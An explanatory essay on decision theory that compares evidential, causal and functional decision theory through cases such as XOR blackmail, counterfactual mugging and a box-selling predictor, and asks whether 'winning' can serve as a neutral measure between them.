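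As with the termites, a program that follows EDT pays if it gets the message. Programs that follow CDT or FDT refuse. Their losses over all the occasions on which the researcher might write are:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that would pay | They get the message and lose $100 million | They get no message and lose $150 million | $100.2 million |
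| Programs that would refuse | They get no message and lose nothing | They get the message and lose $150 million | $0.6 million |

Scandals are equally common for both kinds of program. The payers lose $99.6 million more on average, and all of it goes to the researcher.

An evidentialist can answer, as Ahmed and Price did about baseball, that among programs that have received the message, those that pay are $50 million better off than those that refuse. But the payers get it 249 times as often, because the researcher writes to them whenever nothing is wrong, and to refusers only when something is. Paying adds an expense without protecting a program from anything.

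This case is more damaging to EDT than the baseball bets. It doesn't depend on how CDT would treat the announcement, since paying costs the program $100 million whether or not there is a scandal. The researcher also has an excellent reason to look for programs that follow EDT.

### Paying for more bad news

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think XOR blackmail is close to the right kind of test but would prefer one without an exotic predictor. The title comes from Lewis's complaint that EDT recommends managing the news, like an ostrich with its head in the sand. They don't think Newcomb's problem supports this complaint, because FDT also recommends one-boxing, and for reasons other than getting good news.

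In their case, kidnappers have tossed a fair coin. They will let John go if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. While he waits, they show him a coloured light in each of two rounds. The light is red 90% of the time on tails and 10% of the time on heads, and otherwise green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that the light in any later round is red too. Between the rounds they erase his memory. He is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

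Paying can't do anything about the coin. But consider 200 men in John's position, with the coin landing heads for half of them, and count how many red lights they see:

| | Red lights seen by men who will go free | Red lights seen by men who will be tortured | Share of red lights that precede torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody pays | 20 | 180 | 90% |
| If everybody pays | 29 | 189 | 86.7% |

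Paying causes extra red lights that are unrelated to torture, so each red light is slightly weaker evidence of torture. If John supposes that he pays, he therefore thinks torture a little less likely, so under EDT he should pay. Under CDT and FDT, he should keep his dollar.

Some philosophers think that evidence about where you are in time shouldn't affect your beliefs about what the world is like. On that view, paying would leave the probability of torture unchanged. To rule out this response, Isaacs and Levinstein give a second version in which another coin toss determines which of the two lights is bright and which is dim. No two of John's experiences are then alike, so the figures in the table follow on all the main views.

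Another familiar defence of EDT, from the philosopher Ellery Eells, doesn't help either. He argued that an agent can notice the inclination that causes both her choice and the prediction. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT recommends two-boxing after all. In John's case the evidence comes from the act of paying itself, so noticing an inclination would make no difference.

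Payers and non-payers get tortured equally often, and payers are poorer. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that the argument from wealth counts against EDT here. An evidentialist who compares people by what they know when they choose could still point out that a smaller share of the payers' red lights precede torture. But she then has to count a man twice if he sees two red lights, and credit him with a success because he paid to see the second one. This is the hardest of these cases for her, since she can't point to people who had more money, as she could in Newcomb's problem.

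### A purchase that loses money on average

CDT's opponents have looked for a similar case in which its followers give away money they could have kept. Soares and Fallenstein devised an early version of a blackmail case in which the blackmailer targets only people who will pay. Followers of CDT lose money in it, but once the demand has arrived, paying costs them less than refusing, so a causalist can again say that they made the best of a bad situation.

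Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a problem where this excuse is not available. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Both think her prediction has a 75% chance of being right, and the buyer has no way to choose at random that she can't predict.

If he buys a box, there is a 25% chance that it holds $3, so on average he gets 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Under EDT, he should therefore buy nothing.

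CDT uses the probability that a box is full before he takes his own choice into account:

1. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy the first box or the second, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. They add up to 1.
2. The first box is full unless she predicted that he would take it, so the probability that it is full is p₀ + p₂. For the second box it is p₀ + p₁.
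3. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. So at least one of them is 0.5 or more.
4. CDT therefore values one of the boxes at 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more, and tells him to buy it.

As soon as the buyer has bought the box, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty. He could have known this beforehand, because he knew how well she predicts him.

Lewis's excuse is much weaker here than in Newcomb's problem, as we can see by applying Gallow's formula. The columns show what the seller leaves for people who regularly make each choice, and the rows show what each choice would earn from those boxes:

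| | Left for people who buy the first box | Left for people who buy the second box | Left for people who buy neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the first box earns | −$0.25 | at least $1.25 | at least $1.25 |
| Buying the second box earns | at least $1.25 | −$0.25 | at least $1.25 |
| Buying neither earns | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem would have been poorer if she had taken only the opaque box. But someone who regularly buys the first of these boxes would have been richer if he had kept his dollar, even holding fixed everything the seller did. The causalist can point out that people who buy neither box usually walk away from two full ones, as the last column shows. However, people who buy a box to get that money usually find it empty.

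The loss becomes certain if the seller visits on Monday and offers to cancel Tuesday's sale in return for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to refusing both boxes. He expects to buy one on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by refusing to pay on Monday and buying neither box on Tuesday. He is in much the same position as Wells's Eva, who followed EDT and paid a fee to avoid her own later choice. The fault lies in his choice on Tuesday, since a person who follows EDT on Monday and knows that she will follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

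The seller needs very little accuracy, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict a causalist well enough. If she names the right box 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the other one. CDT still values one of the boxes at least 5 cents above its price, and the buyer loses 5.5 cents on average. Most people are at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a program that plays rock-paper-scissors against visitors to a website. After about 2.2 million rounds, it had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it had lost. The buyer can escape by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, but she could watch for the coin and empty the boxes of anyone who uses one.

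A better reply is to change CDT a little. A buyer could consider a range of probabilities for each box and judge each purchase by the most pessimistic one he takes seriously, and so would buy nothing. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing pays more whatever he believes. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest this change themselves. Their case is therefore a serious objection to the usual formula for CDT, but it doesn't show that two-boxing is a mistake.

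### What a tally of cases leaves out

With so many cases available, it is tempting to add up the wins. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* proposes to give each problem a weight, multiply it by what each theory earns there, and compare the totals. Let n, r and a be the weights of Newcomb's problem, Revenge and Apology. From the winnings in the first table,

FDT's lead over CDT = $999,000 × n + $1,000,000 × (a − r).

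The post argues that Revenge and Apology are mirror images and should have equal weights. With equal weights, they cancel out, and FDT wins because of Newcomb's problem. But two games can be equally easy to describe without being equally common. If Newcomb's problem has a weight of 1%, CDT wins once Revenge's weight exceeds Apology's by just under one percentage point. Revengeful demons are probably rarer than people who reward trustworthiness, but nobody has measured how common either is.

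Counting cases amounts to giving each one the same weight, so it doesn't avoid the problem of how to weight them. It also ignores the stakes, which whoever invents a case can set as high as they like.

Oesterheld and Conitzer offer one reason to expect some problems to be more common than others. A seller who can predict followers of CDT makes money from them, so she has an incentive to seek them out. The researcher who writes to trading programs has the same incentive to seek out followers of EDT. Nobody profits from setting up Newcomb's problem, which gives people a million dollars for leaving $1,000 on a table. This is a sensible way to think about frequency, but it only helps us work out which problems people would set up if they could predict each other well. We would also need to know how often they can do that.

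The scores also depend on whom we average over:

| Case | Averaged over everyone who might face it | Compared among people who know the same things when they choose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball bets | EDT does worse than always betting on the Yankees, by $1.40 | EDT does better by $1 |
| Weatherson's game | EDT does worse than Gallow's theory, by 85 | EDT does better by 10 on tails, where they choose differently |
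| The scandal message | EDT does worse by $99.6 million | EDT does better by $50 million |
| John's red light | EDT's followers suffer as much torture and pay for it | Torture follows 86.7% of their red lights instead of 90% |
| The two boxes for sale | CDT does worse by $0.25 | CDT does worse by $0.25 |

The right-hand column ranks acts by the quantity EDT maximises, so EDT could hardly lose there. This ranking is no more neutral than the one causalists would make by holding fixed whatever the choice can't affect.

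The usual mistake is to choose a theory first and then collect the problems in which it does well, calling the others unfair or far-fetched. Weatherson's x shows how easily the winner can change. To avoid this mistake, a person can decide which problems to admit, and whom to average over, before she looks at the results, and then apply the same rule to cases that count against her own theory. A causalist who cites the average loss of $100.2 million against EDT has averaged over programs that never got the message as well as those that did. If she likewise averages over people who see a full box and people who see an empty one in the transparent Newcomb problem, her own theory loses by $979,000. She can still object that paying the researcher wastes $100 million whether or not there is a scandal, but that is an argument about what the payment causes, which evidentialists already know.

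## Whether theories differ in their aim or in the means they allow

A causalist and an evidentialist arguing about the scandal message both want the trading program to keep its money. It would be easier to judge claims about winning if we knew whether people like them want different things or want the same thing and count on different ways of getting it. There are three common views about this:

- Decision theories are tools, and we can rank them by what their users get.
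- All the theories share one aim and differ only in the means they let an agent count on.
- "Winning" has no content until a decision theory supplies it.

### One formula and three ways to suppose

We can write EDT, CDT and FDT as a single formula:

Value of option A = the sum, over all states S, of P(S, supposing A) × u(A, S)

All three rules use the same utilities u(A, S), but they differ in how the agent supposes that she takes the option. Philosophers illustrate this with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, because we know that Kennedy was shot. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is probably false. EDT uses the first kind of "if", and CDT uses the second. FDT also uses the second kind, but applies it to the output of a function instead of to an act.

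| Rule | What the agent supposes | What she holds fixed | What varies with her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | She learns that she has done A | What she already knows | Everything that A is evidence about |
| CDT | Something outside her sets her act to A | Everything that A can't affect | The effects of A |
| FDT | Her decision function returns A | Everything that doesn't depend on the function's output | Every process that computes the function, and its effects |

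Applied to facts from the earlier cases, the rules give these results:

| Fact | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the student passes her exam | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| A prediction by someone who modelled the agent's reasoning | Varies | Fixed | Varies |
| A prediction based on bowling scores | Varies | Fixed | Usually fixed |
| A condition that causes both smoking and cancer | Varies, unless she can detect her own inclination | Fixed | Fixed |
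| The million she can see in a transparent box | Fixed | Fixed | Varies |

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper defending FDT, says that EDT treats spurious correlations as relevant to a decision, CDT treats relevant ones as spurious, and FDT corrects CDT by also counting logical dependencies. This is a good guide to where the theories diverge, but calling a correlation "spurious" already assumes that EDT is wrong to count it. An evidentialist who takes one box in Neal's town doesn't think her choice affects anybody's bowling score, but she thinks the correlation matters anyway. The last row of the table involves a different disagreement, about whether an agent should hold fixed what she has seen.

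### Do they want the same thing?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the causalist view that a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good." This suggests that evidentialists have the different and rather silly aim of getting good news.

Suppose we offer an evidentialist a pill that would make her penniless but convince her that she was a millionaire. Under EDT, she should refuse, because taking the pill is excellent evidence that she will be penniless, and she cares about the money. A causalist would refuse for much the same reason. Both would also rank the outcomes of Newcomb's problem in the same order: $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000, nothing. John pays for extra red lights while he waits to hear whether he will be tortured. He does this because torture is slightly less probable given that he pays, not because he wants to feel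 better. We may think this is a terrible way to estimate what paying will get him, but his aim of avoiding torture is ordinary.

The theories share an aim if an aim is the outcome a person wants. It is less clear that they share one if an aim is the quantity she tries to maximize. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook, explains that the value EDT gives an act equals the act's desirability, which is roughly how much the agent would welcome the news that she performs it. EDT therefore recommends the most desirable act available. Causalists have to say that a rational person sometimes chooses a less desirable act over a more desirable one, and Schwarz grants that EDT looks more plausible on this point, at least at first.

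The causalist wants the million as much as anyone does, but she doesn't credit one-boxing with the money because one-boxing did nothing to put it in the box. Causalists and evidentialists both say they maximise "expected utility", but they use the term for different quantities, so the shared name doesn't show that they agree.

One reader of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* suggested that CDT is about which act is most rational in a given situation, while FDT is about which algorithm is most rational across all situations. On this view, Newcomb's problem seems paradoxical because a rational algorithm performs an irrational act. Even if each theory answers its own question well, the two still conflict, because Yudkowsky and Soares offer FDT as advice to someone standing in front of the boxes, and she can't follow both theories there.

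### Powers and relations

The word "means" can refer to powers or to relations, which are easy to confuse. A *power* is something an agent has or lacks, such as a way to bind herself, a coin whose flips the predictor can't foresee, or a good memory. A *relation* is a connection between her choice and the rest of the world. Her act may cause something or be evidence of it, or another person may be going through the same reasoning.

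We can tell an extra power from a difference in theory by asking what a follower of a rival theory would do if we gave it to her. If we give a causalist a binding device before the prediction, she will use it and can expect to gain $979,000. If we tell her that her choice matches the prediction 99% of the time, she will say she already knew that and take both boxes. Her choice is linked to the prediction just as the evidentialist's is, but she doesn't rely on that link when she chooses. A gain from an extra power, such as the binding device, belongs with what Wells calls opportunities.

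*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* mixes aims with means when it concludes that only FDT and a few similar theories can "pre-commit". A reader objected that a real pre-commitment leaves your future self nothing to decide, as if under hypnosis, and that people generally can't do this. If you "commit" today to washing the dishes tomorrow, you still have to decide tomorrow whether to wash them.

A traveller who follows FDT hasn't bound himself in this sense. When he gets home from the desert, he could keep his money, and he pays because he judges that paying is best. He takes into account a relation that a causalist disregards, between what he does now and what the driver expected him to do, but he has no power that she lacks. The post is right that he gets the lift without a device, but only if he will follow FDT when it is time to pay and the driver can tell that he will.

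Even if people all had the same powers, they would still disagree about a case called *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails he asks you for $100. On heads he gives you $10,000 if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and he is asking for the money. If he is never wrong, people who would pay gain an average of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and people who would refuse gain nothing. But once the coin has landed tails, paying just loses $100. CDT and EDT recommend refusing, and FDT recommends paying.

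Suppose every agent can commit to how she will act, without penalty, before the game begins, and that any predictor who hasn't yet made his prediction will notice the commitment. In the Newcomb cases, suppose also that the predictor models the agent's reasoning.

| Case | If nobody can bind herself | If everybody can |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with the prediction still to come | CDT: both boxes. EDT and FDT: one | All: one box |
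| The transparent version, with the prediction still to come | CDT and EDT: both boxes. FDT: one | All: one box |
| The lift out of the desert | CDT and EDT: keep the money. FDT: pay | All: pay |
| Counterfactual mugging | CDT and EDT: refuse. FDT: pay | All: pay |
| The scandal message | EDT: pay. CDT and FDT: refuse | All: refuse |
| Newcomb's problem, with a prediction from before her birth | CDT: both boxes. EDT and FDT: one | No change |
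| The dilemma with a twin | CDT: defect. EDT and FDT: cooperate | No change |

In the first five cases, the theories disagree only about what people should do when they can't bind themselves in advance. Followers of every theory would bind themselves to the same policy beforehand if they could. So if one person in the desert can do this and another can't, we learn nothing about their theories from the fact that only one of them gets home.

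The last two disagreements remain even if agents can bind themselves in advance. If the prediction was made before the agent existed, she can't affect it however early she binds herself. In the twin case, suppose each woman can bind only herself, in secret. Defecting still pays $1,000 more whatever the other twin binds herself to do, so a follower of CDT will bind herself to defect. She would need some other means of getting the million, such as a contract that binds both women at once.

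These disagreements are about relations alone, and some questions about relations are factual. Imagine a theory on which people with the same genes are a single agent, so that identical twins should always cooperate. It would do well if both twins followed it, but a follower whose twin was a causalist would cooperate and get nothing. We could find the mistake by observing that identical twins often decide differently. However, no such observation will settle the dispute between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, because they agree about how often the predictor is right.

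### Ranking tools by results

People who think of decision theories as tools find this dispute hard to understand. One reader of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argued that people have strong opinions about which decisions make sense, but nearly all agree about which outcomes are better, such as having more money or not dying in a desert. This reader was baffled that anyone could want to survive and still prefer the algorithm that leaves them to die. Another reader asked whether the better outcome was supposed to result from a single decision or from having a certain algorithm in general.

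People can agree about how good each outcome is and still disagree about who won. In the counterfactual mugging, everyone agrees that $10,000 is better than nothing and that losing $100 is bad. Someone who has just paid is $100 poorer than someone who has just refused, but people who would pay are $4,950 richer on average than people who would refuse, so both the payer and the refuser could say that they won.

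We can rank two chess programs by letting them play, because the rules determine who wins and neither program affects the rules. To rank decision theories by what their users get, we have to work out what people *would* get if they used each theory. Working that out also requires a rule of supposition, so the measure meant to settle the disagreement between the theories is subject to the same disagreement.

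In a post about the lack of performance metrics for CDT and EDT, Caspar Oesterheld argues that neither outperforms the other by any objective measure, and that settling on a measure is about as hard as settling on a decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, each natural measure favours the theory that uses the same kind of supposition as the measure does. In Greene's experiments, for example, two-boxing wins when he holds the prediction fixed, and one-boxing wins when he lets it vary with the act or the theory.

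A comment on the forum post *FDT in an evolutionary environment* shows how easily the choice of measure can determine which theory wins. The commenter argues that once we have a formal measure of utility, the best algorithm is by definition whichever one maximises it, and that EDT does this for a very reasonable measure. The commenter therefore thinks that someone who gets the termite letter should pay the $1,000, and that doing so wins them $999,000. This figure is right for comparing people who have received the letter, since those who pay lose $1,000, while those who refuse have termites and lose $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares think that refusing wins because they average over everyone who might get the letter, and their arithmetic is also correct.

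"Winning" still has some content of its own. Watson, Dudley and the buyer who follows the usual formula for CDT and pays $1 for a box that is probably empty all did badly, whether we hold the boxes fixed or let them vary with the choice. We can say this without first choosing between CDT and EDT. We can also criticise a measure without assuming a rival theory, as Gallow's Erica did with the black and white doors. But we lack a neutral measure for cases where the two suppositions give different results. Bales reached a similar conclusion about the argument from wealth, and Oesterheld's point applies to any claim that one theory outperforms another.

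*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, another forum post, denies that there is a well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. It argues that debates about decision theories are more like debates about the best programming language than like disagreements about the chemical structure of benzene. But programmers can get the same result with different languages, whereas in Newcomb's problem CDT recommends taking both boxes and EDT recommends taking only one. There may be no fact about which recommendation is correct, but the lack of a neutral measure of success doesn't establish this. We can't choose between rival mathematical axioms by comparing how well their followers do, and few people would conclude from that alone that none of the axioms is true.

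### Repeating what has worked

Perhaps we could avoid the question by learning from experience. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) considers an agent who faces a series of problems like Newcomb's. She follows what psychologists call the *law of effect*, repeating choices that were followed by high rewards in similar problems. She doesn't ask what would have happened if she had chosen differently, which she can't test. Oesterheld shows that this procedure leads to EDT.

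He calls the result trivial to prove, and it is easy to see why. The average reward that has followed act A is

the sum, over all states S, of (the share of A-games in which S was the case) × u(A, S).

This is the formula for EDT, with past frequencies in place of P(S | A). The result is still useful, because it shows that EDT can come from a simple habit of repeating what has worked well, which makes EDT look less like a way of managing the news. Oesterheld notes that people often find this surprising, and he thinks it helps us understand how simple decision-making policies, such as those used in artificial intelligence, behave in these problems.

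A causalist can accept the proof without becoming an evidentialist. Suppose a learner has played Newcomb's problem 200 times against a 99% accurate predictor and taken one box in half of the games. She found 99 full boxes when she took one box and a single full one when she took both. Now suppose she looked inside the opaque box after every game. She can then keep two kinds of record:

| What she records | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
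|---|---|---|
| The average reward that followed each act | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| The average that each act would have earned from all 200 pairs of boxes | $500,000 | $501,000 |

She will take one box if she learns from the first record and both if she learns from the second. An evidentialist may think the second record is irrelevant, but the experience doesn't determine which record to learn from.

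In a long series of games, the predictor may base his predictions on her earlier choices. Taking one box today would then help to fill tomorrow's box, and even CDT may recommend it. So one-boxing could be a profitable habit for reasons a causalist accepts, without being rational in a game she will play only once.

The learner's choice also depends on which past problems she counts as similar. In Neal's example, someone who learned from the whole population's results would take one box. But a member of group A who learned only from her own games would find, after a great many of them, that taking both boxes paid her more.

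The scandal message is a worse case for this kind of learner. A program that looks back only at the occasions when it got the message will learn to pay, because paying cost it less than refusing. The researcher then writes to it far more often, but paying still looks better than refusing. To notice that it is losing money, the program would have to add up its results over all the occasions on which the researcher might write.

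### Four things that winning could mean

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) extend this kind of doubt from decision theory to rationality in general. In their work on AI safety, they often hear that we should choose the decision theories, or the ways of forming beliefs, that win. They examine four things this could mean and argue that each leaves most of the important choices open.

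**Avoiding sure losses.** Everybody agrees that you shouldn't follow a plan when you are certain that another would be better. Many arguments for *Bayesianism*, the view that you should have exact probabilities and maximise expected utility, try to show that people who break its rules are open to sure losses. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that these arguments show only that you should act *as if* you had some probabilities and utilities, not which ones to have or that you must calculate with them.

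You could avoid sure losses without having exact probabilities. Suppose a $5 ticket wins $10, and you think the chance of winning is somewhere between 30% and 60%. The expected value of buying is then between −$2 and $1, so neither buying nor refusing is better across the whole range, and you may do either. Clifton and DiGiovanni mention a rule for choosing whole plans in this way that protects you from sure losses. In reply to a reader, they said it wouldn't protect someone who worked out a new plan at every step unless she also rejected plans that looked worse from her earlier point of view. Hedden thinks nobody is required to respect an earlier point of view in this way.

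This standard counts against the buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday so that he won't buy a box on Tuesday, since he could have kept all his money. But it can't settle Newcomb's problem, because causalists and evidentialists disagree about which plan is "certain to be worse". A causalist is certain that one-boxing gets her $1,000 less than two-boxing would, and an evidentialist thinks this is the wrong comparison.

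**Doing well in the long run.** Some methods are guaranteed to approach the best possible performance if you can keep trying strategies and observing the results. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that we haven't observed the outcomes they care most about, such as whether an intervention prevents a catastrophe, and that some mistakes leave no second chance. Newcomb's problem raises a similar difficulty because you play only once. Researchers often judge these methods by *regret*, which is how much more you would have earned with the best strategy. In a series of Newcomb games, we would have to decide whether to calculate regret from the boxes as they were filled or as they would have been filled if you had used a different strategy.

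**Doing what has worked before.** Past success matters to us mainly as evidence of future success. Trusting your gut may work for judging people's characters but not for picking shares, and we expect this difference because we have some idea of what causes it. So we need beliefs about whether whatever made a method succeed before will do so again. If we justify those beliefs by the past success of our way of forming beliefs, we need a further reason to expect that success to continue. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that the justification must end in principles we accept for reasons other than past success. The same applies to Oesterheld's learner, who needs a reason for treating one group of past games as similar to the next game.

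Some people may judge a theory by whether it gives the answers that seem right. Someone who feels sure that winning means refusing to pay a blackmailer may count it against a theory that it recommends paying. Clifton and DiGiovanni think that if you assess acts by their consequences, you can't also count a theory's recommending a particular act in its favour. This seems too quick, because a judgement about a case can be evidence that a rule is mistaken without being what makes it mistaken. Many people would give up a theory that told them to take the box with the bomb in MacAskill's case, and they could do so while still caring about consequences. But their judgement is then a separate reason against the theory. It doesn't show that people who follow the theory get worse results on average, and in this case they don't.

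Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we also need principles not derived from any standard of performance, such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses. They admit that probably, in some sense, "anything goes", but they compare this with ethics, where people without a neutral measure can still reflect on which principles they find most convincing. Decision theory seems to have principles of this kind too, such as the causalist's principle that you should hold fixed whatever your choice can't affect and the evidentialist's principle that you should prefer the act you would most like to learn you had performed.

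Some readers doubted that anybody holds the view under attack. One had never met anyone who thought that avoiding sure losses was enough to tell you what to do, and objected to phrases like "we often encounter claims" that named no one. Clifton and DiGiovanni conceded that citations would have helped. The complaint is fair as far as sure losses go. But people do claim that one decision theory is better than another because it gets more utility, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in print for FDT. Another reader defended the essay as an answer to this view, that one-boxing is objectively better because you get more money.

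One reader objected instead that the essay overlooks how choices can affect which situations arise. In the transparent Newcomb problem, for example, a plan that looks worse in each situation can still win because it makes the good situation more likely. The reader considered talk of winning useful because it draws attention to which possibilities are real.

This is a good criticism of anyone who compares plans one situation at a time. But the woman who can already see her million is in the good situation, so the reader has to explain why she should still count the situations she might have been in. FDT explains this by not holding fixed what she sees, but a reader who relies on that explanation is using FDT to decide what counts as winning.
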